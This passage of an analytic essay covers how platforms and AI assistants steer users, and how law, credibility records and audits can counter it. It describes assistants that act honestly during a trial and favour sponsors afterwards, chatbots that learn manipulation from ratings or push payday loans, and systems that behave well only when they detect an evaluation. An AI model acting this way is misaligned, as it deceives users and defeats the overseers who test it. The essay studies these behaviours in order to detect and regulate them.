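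Collina and colleagues assume that an assistant follows the same rule during and after the trial, because retraining a model is expensive. But owners can change a model's instructions overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and an assistant might recognize a trial from the questions.

Suppose both of the doctor's assistants give honest advice during the trial, then go back to favouring their sponsors. Both look perfect in the trial, so neither owner can win her over by offering honest advice, and the proof fails. She could keep checking results after the trial and switch when they get worse, but she would then be choosing repeatedly between assistants that can react to her.

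### Repeated choice with credibility records

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that makes repeated choices while shopping for a user. In each round, it asks n platforms for one item each. A platform can exaggerate how well its item suits the user but can't change the item. If an item is really worth r, on a scale from 0 to 1, the platform describes it as worth r + λ(1 − r), where λ is between 0 and 1.

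The program keeps a credibility record for each platform, which starts at zero, and subtracts it from that platform's claims. It then picks an item with some randomness, favouring those with high adjusted claims. Using the item reveals its true value, and the program moves that platform's record a fraction η of the way towards the amount by which the claim exceeded that value. For example, if a platform keeps describing items worth 0.6 as worth 0.8 and η is 0.2, its record rises to 0.04 after one pick and about 0.18 after ten.

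Without records, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim a perfect match every time, so the program can only choose at random. With them, the user's average gain over T rounds, compared with staying on one original platform, is at least

G − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν)

Here G is what the user would gain if all descriptions were accurate, ν measures the randomness in the program's choices, and δ is the most that any platform's exaggeration varies over time. Ψ depends on ν and η, and is about 13.4 when ν is 0.1 and η is 0.2.

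Platforms don't have to be honest for this to work, because the records correct for steady exaggeration. But learning takes time, and with 16 platforms, steady exaggeration and a G of 0.1, the formula guarantees that the user is no worse off only after 2,145 rounds, or nearly six years at one request a day. Variation is even more damaging, because if exaggeration varies by just 0.02, the last term is 0.1 and cancels the whole gain.

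Adding platforms can hurt the user at first. Suppose the original platform's items are worth 0.5, one new platform's are worth 1, and 30 other new platforms' are worth 0, but all 32 claim a perfect match. Over the first 16 rounds, the user averages less than 0.1, compared with 0.5 for staying with the original platform.

The model also restricts what platforms can observe. They can use the requests they receive, their own catalogues, and their past descriptions and earnings. They can't see the random part of the program's current choice, and the program doesn't show them its records or their rivals' offers. The proof of the guarantee relies only on platforms not seeing the random part, as with exponential weights.

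Hiding the records still helps, because a platform that could see them would know when it had regained enough trust to start exaggerating again. But a platform might work this out from its own earnings. Timing its exaggeration this way would increase δ, and the guarantee gives no protection once δ is large.

The researchers simulated platforms that learned from their earnings how much to exaggerate, without the limit on δ that a useful guarantee needs. With 16 platforms and 4,096 rounds, users lost 0.039 on average without records and gained 0.048 with them, though about a third still did worse than on their original platform. In a second simulation, based on Amazon products, the average loss fell from 0.014 to 0.008 with records, and about two thirds of users did worse. These results depend on how the simulation measures an item's value. When it predicted values from customer ratings instead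 of product descriptions, the average user gained slightly.

Competition can encourage exaggeration even when no one asks for it. In *Toolflation* (2026), language models given neutral instructions wrote descriptions for sellers of software tools. With every model, the descriptions came to claim more than the originals, but the extent to which they went beyond the evidence varied about tenfold between models.

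*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested records in a market where language models played the users, the shopping program and the platforms. A third of the platforms exaggerated by stressing an item's strengths and playing down its limits. Without records, these platforms won 73% to 78% of the top places in the program's rankings. With records, their share fell to between 36% and 41%, and users bought the item that best matched their known tastes about 6 percentage points more often.

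Even with records, increasing the number of platforms from 6 to 24 lowered purchases of that item by 13 points. At least one platform proposed it more often, but the item faced more competition for the three places on the shortlist.

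## Legal bans on manipulation, and tests an auditor can run

Learning and competition protect users only if companies' incentives and users' feedback happen to be right, but a law can restrict steering directly. The European Union has two main laws for this: the AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI systems, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, including how they rank posts and products.

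### What the AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the EU's executive interprets it, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. An authority has to establish four things:

1. A company put the AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
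2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

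There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual global turnover, according to Pingen (2025).

Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and they count even if the person notices the attempt but can't resist it. Either kind can count without any human intending it. The guidelines mention that a system trained on human feedback can learn to manipulate users because manipulation earns better ratings, as the therapy chatbots in an earlier section did. But if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions, the second condition isn't met.

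To judge whether a system distorts people's behaviour, authorities consider how the "average consumer" of EU consumer law, who is reasonably well informed and observant, would typically react. They don't have to prove that any particular percentage of people changed their behaviour. If a system tailors its influence to individuals, authorities can consider its effect on a specific person instead. This matters for chat assistants, because one that misleads only the most susceptible 2% of users might have no effect on the average user.

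Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines set no monetary threshold. Authorities weigh how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

### Recommenders and chatbots under the ban

The guidelines give these examples, although each real case needs its own assessment.

| System | How the guidelines treat it |
|---|---|
| Recommender with a transparent algorithm that follows users' preferences and gives them control | Lawful persuasion |
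| Music service that detects moods and suggests matching songs, but limits depressing ones | Allowed, because significant harm is unlikely |
| Advertising system that secretly detects emotions and offers dearer products when someone is likeliest to buy | Manipulation, banned if significant harm is likely |
| Well-being chatbot that leads users to exercise dangerously, without rest or water | Banned, even if the provider didn't intend it |
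| Chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking | Allowed, because the health benefits outweigh temporary discomfort |

Much of the steering described earlier would probably fall outside the ban. The chatbots that talked readers into sponsored e-books, for example, affected purchases of about $7 each. The guidelines take into account how many people are affected, but they also require a significant effect on individuals, so many small losses may not be enough. The ban is more likely to cover a chatbot that leads someone in financial trouble to a payday lender. EU consumer law has no such threshold and could still apply to the smaller losses.

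The seller who gives an item away and then charges for it tells the buyer nothing false, so the practice is hard to call deceptive. The argument for deception is stronger for the assistant whose recommendations are right exactly half the time. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision, so an assistant that claims to work for the user while withholding what it knows might meet the second condition.

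### What platforms must disclose and offer

Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. The ban applies even without significant harm, but it excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count more than others. The theory of persuasion assumes that users know the adviser's rule, and this explanation gives them part of that knowledge. But a platform can list its criteria without publishing exact weights, so users still can't work out how far to discount a recommendation. In the e-book experiment, labels and a warning made people only slightly less likely to choose sponsored books.

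Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. If this version ignores everything the user does, the user's choices can't change later feeds, so policy regret equals external regret. A chronological feed comes close, though any earlier influence on whom the user follows still affects what it shows.

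Under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, the largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their design. Chat assistants and other AI products can fall outside the DSA if their providers aren't online intermediaries, but the AI Act's ban covers them either way.

### Enforcement against deceptive and addictive design

X received the first DSA fine, of £104 million, in December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. One of the Commission's objections was that anyone could buy X's blue checkmark, which misled users about whether X had verified an account.

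Cases since then have focused on design that keeps people using a service. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, points out that "addictive design" has no precise definition and treats it as a property of the whole service. Endless scrolling removes natural stopping points, notifications bring people back, and the recommender supplies rewards at unpredictable moments, as a slot machine does.

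In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the DSA, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. It also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. The fine could be up to 6% of global turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

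Later that month the Commission opened proceedings against the shopping site Shein, partly over the points and other rewards it gives users for activity. In July it issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, which could lead to a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026). Most recently, on 6 November, the EU told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

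In the earlier model of the impulsive self, compulsory breaks help users if they weaken the impulse to see one more item. Whether real breaks weaken it is an empirical question.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on deceptive and addictive design and unfair personalization. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on the text before it became law.

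In the United States, authorities rely more on general consumer law and lawsuits. States have sued TikTok, alleging that its addictive features damage children's mental health. At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. To prove unfairness, it has to show substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Deception requires only that a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Hiding a sponsor could therefore break US law even if each customer lost only a few dollars.

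### Measuring how far a platform can move its users

An authority that wants to prove distortion needs to know what people would have done otherwise. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this. Write z(u) for what user u does now, and z_f(u) for what they would do if the platform made a change f, such as a new ranking. For n users, the platform's performative power is

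P = max_f (1/n) Σᵤ E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ]

where dist measures the size of the difference and E is the average over chance. The investigator chooses which users, behaviour and possible changes to consider.

As an invented example, suppose three people watch short clips every day and the platform could switch to either of two new rankings.

| | Minutes now | Minutes with ranking A | Minutes with ranking B |
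|---|---|---|---|
| First viewer | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Second viewer | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Third viewer | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 36.7 | 31.7 |
| Average change per person | | 6.7 | 8.3 |

If these are the only possible changes, performative power is 8.3 minutes. Ranking B hardly affects average viewing, but it changes individuals' habits more than ranking A does, and in this measure one person's increase doesn't cancel another's decrease.

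The investigator doesn't have to know the platform's aims, its profits or the boundaries of its market. Testing any one change gives a lower bound on how large an effect the platform can have, since other changes it could make might have larger effects.

A platform's performative power also limits how much it can gain by steering users. A platform can predict behaviour better by learning from past data or by making people more predictable, as the simulated news feed did when it polarized its users. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can reduce the platform's average prediction error by at most 4LP more than learning from past data can, where P is the platform's performative power and L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in behaviour. A platform with little performative power therefore has little reason to steer users for this purpose, while a platform with a lot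 of it has the opportunity but may not use it.

A platform has less of this power when people have alternatives. In one of the paper's models, people adapt to a platform's rules only if the cost is no more than what they gain by using that platform instead of their next best option. A video maker who could earn $100 a month on one site and $70 on another would spend at most $30 a month adapting to the first site's ranking. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero. A monopolist's power is greatest when it can treat every user differently. These results assume that people know the rules and can switch freely, which is true of few feed users.

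### An experiment on search results

Carroll and colleagues observe that outside researchers rarely get permission to test a live recommender, since the results might embarrass its owner. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) got around this with a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them, without adding or rewriting anything. The extension chose an arrangement at random for each new search and took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay to notice.

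Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used it in their everyday searches. The analysis covers 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

| Change on Google | Effect on clicks for the demoted result |
|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | 44% fewer (from 43% of clicks to 24%) |
| First result moves down two places | More than half lost |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% fewer |
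| First result moves down one place and the page gains advertisements and shopping boxes | 66% fewer |

The last row is less certain because it covers only the 3.2% of searches where Google would have shown a shopping box. Quality also mattered, since Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

The researchers designed the experiment around a real case. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's owner €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites and giving its own service a prominent box. Google challenged the Commission's analysis of clicks, among other things, but the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

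The researchers use a hypothetical comparison site to show how an investigator could apply the numbers. The site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors arrive while it ranks first or second. If the average loss of clicks is 80% of the measured 66%, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 66%, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. But the effects are large, and the Commission had found a similar loss for a two-place drop in the UK. The experiment is strong evidence that a search engine can redirect people, though it doesn't show whether they were worse off with the pages they visited instead.

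### Testing whether a feed treats two people alike

Other legal rules concern what a platform shows. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed an audit for any rule that requires an algorithm to behave similarly for two kinds of user. One of their examples is a rule that the medical articles a reader is shown about COVID-19 should not depend on the reader's politics.

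The auditor enters two user histories that differ only in the relevant respect, and the algorithm produces a feed of m posts for each. The users can be imaginary, and the auditor doesn't need to see how the algorithm works. The test treats each feed as random draws from a distribution with r unknown parameters, such as the share of posts on a topic. Its starting assumption is that the parameters are the same for both users. Write θ̃ and θ̃′ for the estimates from the two feeds. The platform fails if

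(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

The Fisher information, I, measures how much information each post provides about the parameters, so it is large when posts are alike and small when they vary. On the right, χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) is a standard statistical cutoff, and ε is the false alarm rate the auditor will accept.

Suppose a rule forbids loan advertisements from depending on whether a user seems short of money. The only parameter is p, the share of posts that advertise loans, and the left side becomes (p − p′)²/(p(1 − p)). With ε at 5%, the right side is 7.68/m.

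| Posts per feed | Loan advertisements for the comfortable user | Loan advertisements for the user short of money | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 (10%) | 30 (20%) | 0.111 | 0.051 | Fail |
| 50 | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) | 0.111 | 0.154 | Pass |
| 150 | 75 (50%) | 90 (60%) | 0.040 | 0.051 | Pass |

Cen and Shah prove that, in the limit of long feeds, a platform that treats both users alike fails the test with probability at most ε. With one parameter, the test also detects real differences as well as any unbiased test with the same false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that the algorithm draws posts independently, but real feeds often avoid showing similar posts together.

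Under this guarantee, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. In the second row, for example, the platform passes only because the feeds are short. Testing many pairs also makes a false failure more likely. With 100 independent pairs and ε at 5%, a platform that complies perfectly will fail at least one test more than 99% of the time, so Cen and Shah suggest allowing it to fail a set share of pairs.

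Very long feeds create the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become detectable. Two feeds in which loan advertisements make up 10% and 10.5% of posts would fail the test at about 28,000 posts. The *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) instead uses "tolerant" tests, which let an auditor look only for differences too large to accept.

The audit compares the posts in two feeds in order to protect users' decisions. Cen and Shah link posts to decisions through an imaginary "most gullible user", who takes everything in the feed at face value. Under certain assumptions about how people decide, this user's decisions depend on the feed at least as much as any other user's. If the most gullible user would draw much the same conclusions from both feeds, more sceptical users should too.

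### What the audit costs the platform

Cen and Shah define the cost of a rule as the most the platform could earn without the rule minus the most it can earn while passing the audit. They prove that this cost can be zero if the feed has some feature that doesn't affect the platform's earnings, and changing that feature makes posts varied enough to pass.

For example, suppose a platform's earnings depend only on the average political slant of a feed. Two users get 100 posts each, and their averages differ by 0.4 on some scale. If slant has a standard deviation of 1 within each feed, the left side of the test is 0.16 and the right side is 0.12, so the platform fails. If the platform doubles the standard deviation by adding more extreme posts from both ends of the political scale, without changing the averages, its earnings stay the same but the left side falls to 0.04 and it passes.

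Cen and Shah see this as an advantage, because the audit encourages platforms to show people a wider range of views. But the average lean of the two feeds differs as much as before, and the platform passes because the difference is harder to detect in 100 posts. With 400 posts in each feed, it would fail again. Complying would also hurt the platform more in practice if variety itself affected engagement. The paper is entirely theoretical and reports no audits of real platforms.

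### Using both tests on one part of the ban

Part of the third condition of the AI Act's ban is that the person makes a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". For example, an authority might suspect that a chatbot sponsored by a payday lender leads people to take out loans.

To measure performative power, an auditor could randomly assign users to the current chatbot or to one without the sponsor's instructions. If 6% of the first group and 2% of the second take out a loan, the chatbot's performative power over borrowing is at least 4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the chatbot changes decisions, but it doesn't show that the chatbot impaired anyone's ability to decide, because clear and honest information about a useful loan could have the same effect.

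With Cen and Shah's audit, the authority could send the chatbot pairs of messages from imaginary users who differ only in how short of money they seem. If the chatbot recommends the lender much more often to users who seem short of money, that is evidence of targeting. This evidence would also be relevant to Article 5(1)(b), which bans harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or economic situation. But a chatbot that pushes the loan equally hard on everyone would pass the audit, and so would a feed with the same infinite scroll for all its users. The authority also can't tell from the audit whether anyone borrowed as a result.

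Neither test reveals intent, though internal documents or the sponsor's instructions could show that the company wanted this result. The ban doesn't require intent, but the authority still has to show that the chatbot used a manipulative or deceptive technique, so it needs to examine the conversations.

The tests can't prove harm to a particular person either. Of every 100 people who use the sponsored chatbot, six borrow, and about two of them would have borrowed anyway, but the experiment can't identify which two. A small average effect can also hide severe harm to a few people. The authority could repeat the experiment among users in financial trouble, but it would need enough of them and couldn't ethically expose them to a loan it expected to harm them.

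Finally, a system may behave differently when someone is testing it. The guidelines describe an AI system that stops its undesired behaviour during an evaluation and resumes it afterwards, and say that the ban may cover this if significant harm is likely. Cen and Shah's audit is vulnerable to this because its imaginary users may look different from real ones. Repeating the audit catches later changes to the algorithm, but not a system that recognizes every audit. The browser extension avoids this problem because it works with real people's searches, but it measures the effect that rearranging results can have, not whether the search engine rearranges them to its own advantage.

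An auditor could ask real users to donate their conversations and compare the chatbot's replies with those it gave the imaginary users. A large difference would suggest that the chatbot recognized the audit, if the two sets of users had similar problems and asked for help in similar ways.
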